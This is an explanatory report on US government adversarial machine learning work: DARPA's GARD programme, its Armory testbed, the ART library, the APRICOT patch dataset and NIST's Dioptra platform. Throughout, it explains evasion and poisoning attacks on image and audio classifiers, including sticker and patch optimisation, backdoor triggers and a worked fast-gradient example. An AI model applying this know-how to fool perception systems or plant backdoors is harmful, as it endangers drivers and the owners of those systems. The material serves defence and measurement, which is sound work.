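# From DARPA's adversarial machine learning research to NIST's testbed and taxonomy

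## What were DARPA and NIST each trying to build?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. These systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and attackers can exploit the way they learn. Two US government agencies have worked on the problem since 2019. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Defense Department, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute, built Dioptra, a software platform for testing models, and published reports that classify the attacks. Both agencies wanted a way to test how well models withstand attacks, but for different reasons.

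### The stop sign

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the notice that introduced GARD, described a stop sign with visual alterations that would give a human driver no trouble. The machine learning in a self-driving car mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA warned that in a real attack, the car would accelerate through the stop sign.

An altered input of this kind is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the term as a modified sample that causes a deployed model to misclassify or misbehave. DARPA gave no source for its story, but the details match an experiment by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and ran images of it through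 a classifier, a model that assigns one label to an image. The classifier assigned the wrong label they had chosen to 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving vehicle.

Finding such a pattern is an optimisation problem. Take an image x, a model f and a wrong label t. In the simplest version the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces the wrong label:

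minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would shift the output, and use it to adjust the pixels step by step. A sticker also has to work from several distances and in different light. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Eykholt and colleagues therefore used stop sign images taken in various conditions, and used a mask to confine the pattern to certain parts of the sign.

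DARPA claimed more than the experiment showed. The stickers fooled a road-sign classifier, but autonomous vehicles more commonly use object detectors, which have to locate a sign in a whole scene as well as name it. A reply published the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported its finding in its title, and the 2019 review made the same point. Researchers later built ShapeShifter, an attack on object detectors. Vassilev and colleagues call attacking detectors a harder problem because the attacker must defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes at once. The stop-sign experiment is therefore good evidence that physical attacks on vision models can work, but rather weak evidence about whether they would have worked on the cars of 2019.

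Measurement was part of the problem. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that the field had no standardised way to test physical attacks, so they devised their own procedure, with a laboratory stage and a field stage. Anyone who wanted to compare another attack or model with theirs first had to decide whether to use the same procedure.

### Attack types and threat models

Putting stickers on a sign is an evasion attack because the attacker changes a model's input at the time of use without changing the model. Real evasion attacks are often crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing web page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

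A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data or the training process, and the damage shows up once the model is in use. In BadNets, an attack from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and switched their labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch. This is called a backdoor, and it is hard to notice because the model behaves normally on everything else. Other poisoning attacks degrade the whole model. An early one planted training emails labelled as spam but full of words from legitimate mail, so the spam filter began to reject legitimate messages.

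In a privacy attack, the attacker queries a model to recover information about its training data or parameters. Membership inference, for example, can establish whether one person's medical record was in the training set, and model extraction reconstructs details of the model. NIST's *Motivation* page in the Dioptra documentation also calls these by an older name, oracle attacks.

To run a test, the tester needs to know the type of attack and have a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between attackers who want to make a system unavailable, force wrong outputs or extract restricted information. They also ask what the attacker can change, for instance whether the attacker controls training data, the model's parameters, its source code or only the inputs, and whether the attacker can set the labels on poisoned training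 samples.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume this level of knowledge to see the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Black-box attacks are still a serious threat because recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the result against the target. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

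A score for a defence therefore means little unless the tester states the threat model. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test items that a model classifies correctly under attack. Suppose one laboratory reports 60% for a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and another reports 40% for a second defence against an attacker who designed the attack to defeat it. The second defence may well be better. Researchers call the second kind of attack adaptive, and such attacks have repeatedly broken defences. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group that broke 13 published defences this way and another that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. DARPA made a similar complaint in 2019, saying that existing defences guarded against specific, pre-defined attacks and remained vulnerable to others.

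### How DARPA works

DARPA created GARD in response to that complaint. It wanted technology that resists deception, and it set the programme three objectives: to develop theoretical foundations for defensible machine learning, to create and test defensible systems in a range of settings, and to build a new testbed to measure them against threat scenarios. DARPA planned to start with models that process images and go on to video, audio and systems with several sensors. Hava Siegelmann, the programme manager, compared the defence she hoped for to an immune system, which survives an attack and remembers it.

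DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so it funds others to do such work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), its 100 or so programme managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year and spend it mainly through contracts with outside organisations, which DARPA calls performers. In fiscal year 2020, industry received 62% of DARPA's research spending, universities 18%, and federal laboratories and similar government bodies 11%.

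DARPA typically funds an idea for three to five years, long enough to find out whether it is feasible. The programme manager sets milestones in advance and can stop a project that misses them. Programme managers usually serve for less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. DARPA has warned readers of its archive of old programmes that it moves its resources to other priorities when a programme ends, and that the people who ran it may no longer be available to answer questions.

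Someone else must therefore take over the results, a handover usually called transition. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines transition as the migration of new technologies from research to military users. The auditors examined 10 DARPA programmes closely and found four things that helped: military or commercial demand, a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest, active collaboration with the organisation taking over the technology, and clearly defined technical goals. The first two mattered most. The auditors also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority.

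NIST is a civilian agency, so a transfer from GARD to NIST would fall outside the auditors' definition. It would fit a broader definition that the Congressional Research Service also gives, the transfer of knowledge and capabilities from one organisation to another. The choice of definition matters because test code, photographs and vocabulary can all move to NIST without any military user receiving anything.

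### NIST, the NCCoE and MITRE

NIST's ordinary work is measurement. Its Information Technology Laboratory develops tests, test methods, reference data, trial implementations, standards and guidelines, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The guidance in their report is voluntary, so companies can decide whether to use a testing method that NIST publishes. Unlike a DARPA programme, the work has no fixed end date, and NIST intends to update the taxonomy as attacks and defences change.

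Dioptra came from a more practical part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). According to the University System of Maryland's *USM, MITRE Partner to Operate New Cybersecurity R&D Center* (2014), NIST, the state of Maryland and Montgomery County founded the centre in 2012 to help businesses secure their data and digital infrastructure. The centre brings together experts from industry, government and universities to work with products that are already on the market. NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a project on vision in autonomous vehicles, a problem similar to the stop sign example. The centre is developing a public dataset and a testbed with adversarial road conditions for that project.

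MITRE, a not-for-profit corporation, provides much of the organisational support for this work. In 2014 NIST selected it to operate the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, a federally funded research and development centre that supports the NCCoE. The government pays for such centres, and outside organisations run them. SC Media's *NIST taps MITRE to support National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence* put the first three tasks under the contract at $29 million, and MITRE (2024) announced a renewal that runs through 2029. The NCCoE remains part of NIST, but people on a NIST project may be MITRE employees, which matters when tracing who carried what from one agency to the other.

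The NCCoE built Dioptra because attacks, defences, model architectures and datasets can be combined in more ways than any one paper can cover. NIST wanted experiments that researchers could reproduce, track and reuse, with parts they could swap, to advance metrology, the science of measurement. NIST's *AI Research* describes the platform as a testbed for developing metrics and best practices, and as "a shared resource to further AI research across NIST and the community".

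Both agencies wanted a testbed. DARPA needed one for a temporary programme to find out which defences work, whereas NIST was trying to produce the measurement method itself. A testbed can serve DARPA's purpose well and still be a poor fit for NIST's, for example if only its developers can run it.

### Shared measurement infrastructure

A testbed becomes shared measurement infrastructure when different parties can use it and get comparable results. This requires agreed test definitions, reference data, maintained software and independent users.

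The stop sign example shows what each of these involves. A test definition would fix the distances and angles, how much of the sign the stickers may cover, what the attacker knows about the classifier, and what counts as a success. The reference data would be a common set of correctly labeled photographs that every laboratory uses. The software would generate the stickers and compute the score, and someone would have to maintain it as the libraries it depends on change. Then a second laboratory would run the test on the same model, without help from the first, and get nearly the same score.

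This last requirement is the hardest to meet and the easiest to skip. Two groups can download the same free software and still report figures nobody can compare, because one allowed the attacker larger changes or fewer attempts.

### Evidence that a transfer happened

Six kinds of evidence can show that something passed from GARD to NIST, or to anybody else. The examples are hypothetical.

| Kind of evidence | What would show it |
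|---|---|
| Public release | A GARD contractor posts its test code online under a licence that allows reuse. |
| Reuse of code or data | NIST's software imports a GARD library or loads GARD photographs. |
| Movement of people | An engineer who worked on GARD's testbed later appears among the developers of NIST's. |
| Citation of concepts | A NIST report cites a GARD paper for its definition of an attack. |
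| Adoption by third parties | A company with no part in either effort tests its own model with the tools and reports the result. |
| Continued maintenance | Developers still fix faults and issue new versions after DARPA's money stops. |

These kinds of evidence differ considerably in strength. Public release proves only that a transfer was possible. A citation shows that an author knew of an idea, which may have come from the wider research literature that both agencies read. Reused code is stronger evidence because a line in a software file can confirm it, but if the library existed before GARD, NIST could have adopted it without DARPA's help. Movement of people is suggestive but hard to weigh, because an engineer can bring skills that no document records. Adoption and maintenance are the best evidence of whether the tools have outlasted the programme that paid for them, though neither shows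 that NIST was involved.

If no record of a handoff from GARD turns up, there may have been no handoff, or nobody may have recorded it. GAO reviewed the 150 programmes that DARPA successfully completed from fiscal years 2010 to 2014 and could not reliably report how many had transitioned, partly because DARPA had not tracked transitions adequately. GAO recommended that DARPA publish more technical data on finished programmes, but the Defense Department declined.

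## What did DARPA's GARD programme produce?

GARD's public output consists of a testbed called Armory, additions to an existing library of attacks and defences, a set of photographs of physical attacks, and practice material for people who evaluate defences. DARPA also wanted new theory and stronger defences, which are harder to assess.

### The plan

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), divided the work between two kinds of team. Several defence teams would develop theory and defences, and one testbed team would build the software to evaluate them. DARPA barred the defence teams from working on the testbed so that no team could build the test for its own defence. A separate Government Evaluator, not selected through the call, would design the test scenarios and run the evaluations.

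The plan covered 48 months. In the first 12 months, the teams would defend systems with a single sensor, such as one camera. In the next 18, they would defend systems with several sensors of the same kind. In the last 18, they would move to systems that mix different kinds, such as audio and video. They would also add defences that adapt or collect more data during an attack. Every defence team had to work on still images and on audio, video or both.

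DARPA wanted GARD to produce defences against evasion and poisoning attacks but excluded privacy attacks, so the programme is an unlikely source for anything NIST wrote about privacy attacks. DARPA also excluded military datasets and attacks on military systems because it regarded GARD as basic research, and the scenarios would not imitate any particular Defense Department system. This probably made the tools easier to publish, but it left military users with more work to do before they could apply them.

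DARPA also limited the programme to attacks that researchers had already published. Defence teams could not invent new ones for their research, while the testbed team would add attacks as they appeared in the literature and adjust them to the scenarios. Published attacks let every team test against the same methods, but their designers did not know about later defences, so someone still has to rework an attack for a new defence before it counts as adaptive.

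DARPA asked the testbed team for a testbed "in a form usable by other organizations", definitions of new scenarios, results from testing the other teams' defences, and a maintained library of attacks and defences. All teams had to hand over source code and sample input data. DARPA expected the testbed to become open source and wanted it ready for transition by the third phase. But the programme description, schedule and list of deliverables do not name an organisation to take it over, although GAO had reported four years earlier that active collaboration with the receiving organisation helps a transition. Applicants had to describe any plans of their own to commercialise the technology or pass it to a customer.

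DARPA said the size of the awards would depend on the quality of the proposals and the funds available.

### The targets for defences

DARPA proposed two main scores. Judging by its descriptions, they combine four measurements of the same model:

- N is its accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.
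- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, which serves as the baseline.

The defence figure of merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The defence improvement over baseline defence (DIBD) compares that recovery with what the existing defence achieves:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly, and an attack cuts this to 10%. An existing defence raises it to 40%, and a new one raises it to 50%. The new defence has recovered 40 of the 80 lost percentage points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The existing defence recovered 30 points, so the new defence's DIBD is 40/30, or about 1.3. These scores would meet DARPA's goals for the first phase but not for the second.

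| Data | Phase 1 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 2 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 3 (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The final goals were extremely ambitious, and some may have been arithmetically impossible. A perfect defence restores all the lost accuracy, which gives a DFOM of 1, but the highest possible DIBD depends on the baseline. In the example above, a perfect defence would score only 80/30, or about 2.7, and miss the final goal of 3 for images. A score above 100 is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy, so DARPA seems to have assumed that existing defences for sound and video hardly worked. A team could also miss its goal because someone published a better baseline, even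 if its own defence was no worse.

The wording was also ambiguous. Scores vary from one random sample of inputs to another, so DARPA required the target values to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. That could mean that nine in ten samples have to reach the target, or that only one in ten does.

Besides accuracy, DARPA wanted to know how many queries an attack needed, how long a defence took to train and run, and how much energy it consumed. A defence could reach its target and still be impractical because it needed too much computation.

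### How an Armory evaluation works

Two Six Technologies built the testbed, Armory. Its repository lists David Slater and Lucas Cadalzo as authors and carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and change the code. One of Armory's simplest evaluations uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

The user starts with a configuration file, a text file that specifies what to test and how. For an attack, it lists a software module, an attack in that module, and settings such as the attack's strength. According to Armory's documentation, the user then types "armory run" followed by the file's name. The user can override some settings in the command. The software copies these changes into its record of the configuration, so the output shows what actually ran.

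The command launches a Docker container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs so that it behaves the same way on different computers. According to Armory's *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed*, an early description of the package, the container can run on the user's own machine or in the cloud. The user's working folder stays accessible from inside the container, so the user can edit the code and retrieve the results.

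Armory then loads the dataset, downloading it first if necessary. The repository contains checksums for its datasets. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so two laboratories can use it to confirm that they have the same data.

Users then choose one of Armory's baseline models or bring their own from another code repository. They can also add a defence, such as JPEG-compressing each image before classification to try to remove small adversarial changes. Many of the configuration files come in pairs, one "defended" and one "undefended". Running both gives M and P, two of the four accuracies in DARPA's scores.

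The attack usually comes from a separate library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). The attack takes the model and the test images and returns altered images. Armory then runs the model on the altered images and calculates metrics, such as the model's accuracy and the size of the changes. These steps run inside a piece of code called a scenario. When the scenario finishes, Armory saves the metrics to an output folder.

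A second laboratory can therefore repeat an evaluation with the same configuration file, provided that the container and the data are still available. Anyone repeating the 2017 stop-sign experiment would have had to reconstruct the settings from a description in a paper.

### What "scenario-based" means

DARPA complained in 2019 that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that had little to do with security. They typically changed the pixels of a digital image by a tiny amount and reported the drop in accuracy. DARPA wanted each evaluation to have a specific threat model and constraints on both the attacker and the defender. It also wanted at least one physical-world test in every phase.

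Armory's speaker identification scenario, which dates from 2020, for example, tests a system that identifies the speaker in a recording. The attacker may want to avoid recognition or to impersonate a particular person, which is harder because the system must give one specific wrong answer. The attacker works on the digital recording and doesn't need to act in real time. The scenario includes black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks, and its metrics include accuracy and the computation an attack requires.

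The threat model also assumes a perfect acoustic channel, in which the altered sound reaches the system without distortion from a loudspeaker, room or microphone. A real impostor would rarely have one. DARPA noted in 2019 that nobody had yet published a physical attack on audio systems, so GARD, which used only published attacks, had little choice but to assume a perfect channel at first.

Other scenarios deal with poisoning. In one group, the model classifies German traffic signs, and the attacker plants a backdoor by adding an image of bullet holes or a peace sign to some of the training pictures. The configuration files imply two threat models. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker can change both the pictures and their labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct, so checking them won't reveal the poisoning. The corresponding speech scenarios use sounds such as a car horn,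 a whistle or a dog clicker instead of images.

The traffic-sign files compare two published defences against no defence, a "random filter" and a "perfect filter". Judging by their names, the filters are controls, one removing training examples at random and the other removing exactly the poisoned ones. If so, they give the tester lower and upper benchmarks, and a defence that does no better than random removal has achieved nothing, even if accuracy under attack goes up.

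The later files use CARLA, a driving simulator, and require the model to detect or track objects in street scenes. Some of these tests combine more than one type of sensor, which fits DARPA's plan to increase the difficulty from phase to phase. When it announced the tools to the public, DARPA (2021) credited MITRE with generating datasets and scenarios for Armory. The 2019 plan assigned scenario design to the Government Evaluator, so MITRE may well have held that role. MITRE also supports the NIST centre that built Dioptra, but this does not prove that the Armory and Dioptra teams exchanged anything.

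### How ART works, and who started it

Developers build machine learning models with different software frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, each with its own commands. Without a common interface, a researcher who wrote an attack for PyTorch would have to rewrite it for TensorFlow, and any small difference between the two versions could affect the results.

ART solves this problem with wrappers. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a wrapper for each framework that gives every model the same commands. For example, "predict" returns the model's predictions for an input, and "loss_gradient" returns the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to a given label. The attack code uses only these common commands, so a single implementation of an attack works on models from every framework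 that can supply them.

The fast gradient method is the simplest example. For an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, it calculates:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the loss for the model's current label, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to x, and ε is the most each pixel may change. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient value. It raises or lowers every pixel by ε, whichever increases the loss, and ART clips the result to the valid pixel range.

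A toy classifier for three-pixel images calculates z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and labels an image a stop sign if z is above zero. For the image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), z is 0.8, which the standard logistic function converts to a 69% probability of a stop sign. The loss gradient is about (−0.62, 0.93, −0.31), so its signs are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.2, the attack changes the image to (0.4, 0.5, 0.3). This lowers z to −0.4 and the probability to 40%, so the label changes.

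With ε = 0.1 the attack would have failed, because z would still be 0.2. ART can raise ε step by step to find the smallest change that works. In steps of 0.05, it would succeed at 0.15. A real photograph has thousands of pixels whose effects add up, so a far smaller ε can be enough.

The fast gradient method needs only one gradient calculation, which makes it quick but fairly weak. Projected gradient descent, another attack in ART, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back whenever it gets too far from the original. Nicolae and colleagues list 17 attacks in version 1.0.0 of ART.

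The common interface does not make every attack work on every model. The fast gradient method needs gradients, which a model that only returns predictions cannot supply. For such models, ART has attacks that use only predictions, and a wrapper that estimates the gradient from repeated queries. Decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, have their own attack and interface.

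ART also handles defences that change the input before it reaches the model. It calculates the gradient through the defence as well as the model, or approximates it if a step in the defence has no usable gradient. Without this, an attack could fail only because the gradient calculation breaks down, and the tester would overestimate the defence.

DARPA did not start ART. Its own announcement places the library's origin outside GARD, and IBM's paper on ART first appeared in 2018, the year before the call for proposals. DARPA described ART as a platform for academics to share work, but the paper, whose authors nearly all worked at IBM Research, offered the library to software developers as well as researchers.

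GARD's contribution to ART came later. According to DARPA, the programme was adding datasets and evaluation methods and trying to make ART a "definitive standard" for its users. Armory's code is closely tied to ART. It imports attacks directly from ART and has a separate folder for experimental ART features that are not in the published library. ART covers more than GARD did, including the extraction and inference attacks on privacy that DARPA had ruled out, so an organisation that uses ART may be using work that DARPA had no part in.

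### APRICOT

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of physical attacks on object detectors. The name is short for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In Context, and the dataset contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. The nine authors, all at MITRE, wanted to know how well patches work outside controlled experiments and to give other researchers a common set of images for testing defences.

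Each patch is meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there. Braunegg and colleagues give the example of a patch on a road that a self-driving car mistakes for another car, so that it stops or swerves for no reason. They adapted the code of ShapeShifter, the earlier attack on stop-sign detectors, and solved this problem for each patch:

minimise over p: average of L(f(t(x, p)), y′)

Here p is the patch, x is a background photograph, t is a random placement of the patch in that photograph, f is the detector, and y′ is the object the attacker wants the detector to report. The average runs over many backgrounds and placements, with the patch at any angle and between 5% and 50% of the image's size. At each of 500 steps, the software adjusted the patch to lower the loss. A patch that works in all these conditions is more likely to work when a real camera views it from an unknown position.

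The researchers chose ten target objects, among them an apple, a cat, a person and a suitcase. For each object they made one round and one square patch against each of three detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. They printed the 60 patches on matte card, 10 inches wide. Twenty volunteers photographed them with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer received three patches at random and had to photograph them in at least five public locations, indoors and outdoors. A patch usually fills only about 2% of the picture.

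Before looking at the photographs, the researchers pasted the patches digitally into other images to see how well they worked without printing. They counted a success when a detector reported, with more than 30% confidence, an object that overlapped the patch. They discarded boxes more than twice the size of the patch so that real objects nearby would not count. The results below are for the white-box case, in which each patch is tested on the detector it was made for.

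| Detector | Target object, digital | Target object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Braunegg and colleagues concluded that fooling detectors in uncontrolled settings is possible but difficult. The patches also transferred between detectors to some extent. Patches made for Faster R-CNN caused RetinaNet to report a false object in 34% of the photographs, but the attacker's chosen object in only 5%.

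Patch size explains part of the drop in success rate from digital to photographed patches, which might otherwise be attributed entirely to printing and photographing them. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while nearly all the photographed ones covered less than 10%. When only patches below 10% are compared on Faster R-CNN, the success rate for the target object was 7% in the digital test and 15% in the photographs. The success rate for any object still fell, from 80% to 41%. The dataset is therefore good evidence that small patches rarely produce the object an attacker wants, but weaker evidence about large patches, because the volunteers took so few pictures of them at close range.

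The researchers also trained a detector to find the patches, using ordinary photographs with digitally added patches, and taught it to recognise everyday objects at the same time. On APRICOT it reached an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But a detector trained in the same way on patches of random noise, which contained no attack, did almost as well. The first detector had apparently learned to spot bright, busy squares and circles rather than anything specific to an attack. Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about such a detector could probably avoid it by making patches that look more like their surroundings.

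APRICOT's photographs are limited as a benchmark because their patches were made in 2019 to fool three particular detectors and cannot be redesigned to defeat a new defence. Armory includes a related dataset, "dapricot", with its own patch attack. DARPA may have meant this dataset when it said in 2021 that APRICOT lets users project things in 3D, because the original consists of ordinary photographs. APRICOT marked each patch only with a rectangular box. *Segment and Complete* (2021), a paper by other researchers, added APRICOT-Mask, which traces the exact outline of every patch and so helps to test defences that try to cut the patch out of the image.

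It is not certain that GARD paid for the first version of APRICOT. The volunteers took their photographs before the programme's planned start in December 2019, and the paper's acknowledgements do not mention a funder. But DARPA's web page for the programme lists APRICOT among the things that GARD researchers produced. MITRE may have started the work independently and continued it under GARD.

### The self-study material and the 2021 release

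Google Research contributed exercises for people who evaluate defences. DARPA said in its announcement that these were needed because researchers often believed a defence would work against a wide range of attacks, then found that it failed after a minor change to one of them.

The exercises are "test dummies", defences already known to be broken. Each represents a common idea for protecting a model but is not meant to be the best version of it. The learner tries to evaluate the defence properly and work out where it fails. Because the defence is known to be broken, a learner who concludes that it works has made a mistake in the evaluation. With a new defence, a failed attack may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was poor. Armory's tutorials on adaptive attacks have a similar purpose and show users how to write their own attacks or use a substitute model.

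DARPA publicly announced all of this on 21 December 2021, naming Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research as the organisations behind it. Bruce Draper, by then the programme manager, compared the field to cryptography, where researchers publish their methods so that others can try to break them. He hoped that open tools would raise the standard of evaluation in the same way.

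Much of the material was already available. IBM had released ART under an open licence, and MITRE had put APRICOT online in 2019. In practice, the announcement mainly gathered the tools in one place and explained how they fitted together. It was aimed at researchers in general and did not mention NIST or any other organisation that would take over maintaining the tools.

### What the evaluation rounds found

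DARPA planned to evaluate the teams twice a year, which would give eight rounds over four years. Labels in the Armory software roughly match this plan. Its configuration files are labelled for rounds one to seven, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, which lists the software's versions, includes one labelled "for Eval 8". The developers therefore prepared tests for at least eight rounds, but the labels don't show how the defences performed.

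The repository also has 21 documents of baseline results, covering tasks from traffic signs and satellite images to speech recognition. Later users can compare their own results with these baselines, but the baselines do not show whether the defences that DARPA funded did any better.

Neither the 2021 announcement nor the programme's web page gives a score for any of those defences or reports whether a team reached the 2019 goals. DARPA should have these scores, because it required the testbed team to deliver its test results. Outside organisations can judge GARD's tools by using them, but they cannot tell from DARPA's summaries whether any defence came close to recovering 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack.

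## How does NIST's Dioptra testbed work, and what does it take from the DARPA tools?

Dioptra is a general platform for running experiments on AI models. Armory comes with threat scenarios designed by its developers, while a Dioptra user supplies the data, model, attack and metrics as Python functions. Dioptra runs these functions in order and records what happened. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes Dioptra as primarily a platform for executing custom code "in an organized and reproducible manner". In principle, a user could therefore run attacks from ART, or even parts of Armory, inside Dioptra. It is harder to establish whether NIST's own developers did so.

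### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants to test how well a traffic-sign classifier withstands the fast gradient method, a simple attack that shifts every pixel by an amount ε. The laboratory needs four Python functions: one to load labelled photographs, one to load the classifier, one to alter the photographs, and one to score the classifier on the altered versions.

The laboratory first registers these functions with Dioptra. A short marker above each function turns it into a task, and a plugin is a collection of files containing these tasks. NIST's tutorial *Running Hello World* shows beginners how to use the web interface to register a function that prints a greeting. The user creates a plugin, pastes in the code, and fills in a form with the task's name, inputs and outputs. The task's name has to match the Python function's name exactly. Plugins can also contain artifact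 tasks, which save an object such as a trained model to disk and load it later.

Next, the laboratory composes an entry point, a reusable workflow that connects the tasks. Users write it in YAML, a plain-text format for lists and labelled values. The workflow for the traffic-sign test might look like this:

```
signs:
  load_photographs:
    dataset: $dataset
classifier:
  load_classifier:
    name: $model_name
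altered:
  fast_gradient:
    model: $classifier
    images: $signs.images
    epsilon: $epsilon
score:
  robust_accuracy:
    model: $classifier
    images: $altered
    labels: $signs.labels
```

Each name at the left margin is a step. The line below it names the task that the step runs, and the lines after that give the task's inputs. A dollar sign marks a value that comes from elsewhere. The user sets "$epsilon" for each run, while "$signs.images" is the set of photographs that the first step produced. According to NIST's *Declarative Experiment Description*, Dioptra works out the running order from these references. The attack needs the classifier and the photographs, so it runs after the steps that load them. The references must not form a loop.

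Sometimes one step has to run before another that doesn't refer to its output. In an example from NIST's *Task Graph*, one step configures the random number generator and another trains a model. The training step needs nothing that the first step returns, so the user has to declare the dependency. If the user forgets, training may start before the first step has fixed the random numbers, and two runs of the same experiment may produce different models.

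In a separate graph, the user lists the results Dioptra should save and the artifact task that should save each one. NIST's *Entrypoints* explains that a later workflow can take a saved result as an input, so a laboratory can train a model once and test it many times. The user can also vary the settings. With three classifiers, three sets of photographs and four values of ε, the laboratory would get 36 runs from the same entry point. NIST built Dioptra to explore large numbers of combinations like these.

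Saving results, however, makes it easier for the laboratory to make the mistake of testing a new defence with old altered photographs. Reusing them would be quick, but the attack would not be adaptive, because the laboratory made the photographs before it had the defence. APRICOT's printed patches have the same weakness. Dioptra would record such a test accurately, but the user would still have to recognise that it was too easy.

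To run the workflow, the laboratory creates an experiment, attaches the entry point, chooses the settings and submits a job to a queue. It can do this through the web pages or a Python client, both of which send requests to an application programming interface (API). According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, the API puts the job on the queue, and a pool of workers checks for new jobs. Each worker is a Docker container with the packages the job needs. Dioptra comes with one worker for TensorFlow and one for PyTorch, both of which run on ordinary processors. Users can add workers with graphics processors or build their own.

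This arrangement lets a laboratory keep the API on one machine and do the heavy computation on another. The whole platform also runs on a laptop, but demanding attacks will be slow. The queue's name must exactly match the one in the worker's configuration, or the job may wait indefinitely.

The worker then runs the tasks and records log messages, metrics and any saved results. NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines a metric as a numeric value associated with a specific step of a job, so the laboratory's own function determines what the number means. Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 signs correctly before the attack and 540 during it. Its robust accuracy is 54%, because the measure counts all the signs. Under NIST's definition of a metric, another laboratory could count only the 900 signs that the classifier got right at first and store the result, 60%, under the same name.

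### What the type system catches

Before a job starts, Dioptra checks that its tasks fit together. Every input and output has a type, such as text, a whole number or a list of numbers. If one task produces text and the next expects a table of data, Dioptra flags the mismatch, so the laboratory doesn't discover the error several hours into a run. NIST's *Plugin Parameter Types* compares the system to the checks in modern programming languages, which make sure that a function receives input it can handle.

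Users can define their own types, the simplest of which are only names. These names can help distinguish data formats. For example, some software stores a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 1, and other software uses 0 to 255. With ε = 0.2, the fast gradient method changes a pixel's brightness by a fifth of the range in the first format, but by less than a thousandth of the range in the second. The attack on the second format would almost certainly fail, and the classifier would look robust.

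If the laboratory calls both formats "image_array", the check will pass. If it instead defines separate types called "unit_images" and "byte_images", Dioptra can reject a workflow that passes one to a task expecting the other. Under NIST's rules, types with different names are different types, even if the underlying data looks much the same.

Dioptra checks the user's declarations without looking at the actual data, so it can't catch a function that returns something other than what the user declared. Suppose the user declares that "load_photographs" returns images and labels, but a bug makes it return only a list of 100 photographs. Under NIST's rules, Dioptra takes items from whatever list the function returns and stores them under the declared names, so it would store the first photograph as "images" and the second as "labels". The workflow would pass the check, and the user would discover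 the mistake only when a later step failed or produced an absurd score.

NIST acknowledges that type checking does not guarantee correctness. A user can also weaken it by choosing the built-in type "any", which accepts everything. Type checking also cannot detect whether an attack was too weak or the threat model made no sense.

Armory seems to have a simpler check. The file list in uithub's copy of its repository includes a schema that defines valid configuration files, along with some deliberately broken ones for testing. Armory needs less flexibility than Dioptra because its configuration files all feed into scenario code that Armory's developers wrote, while Dioptra has to connect functions that different people may have written independently.

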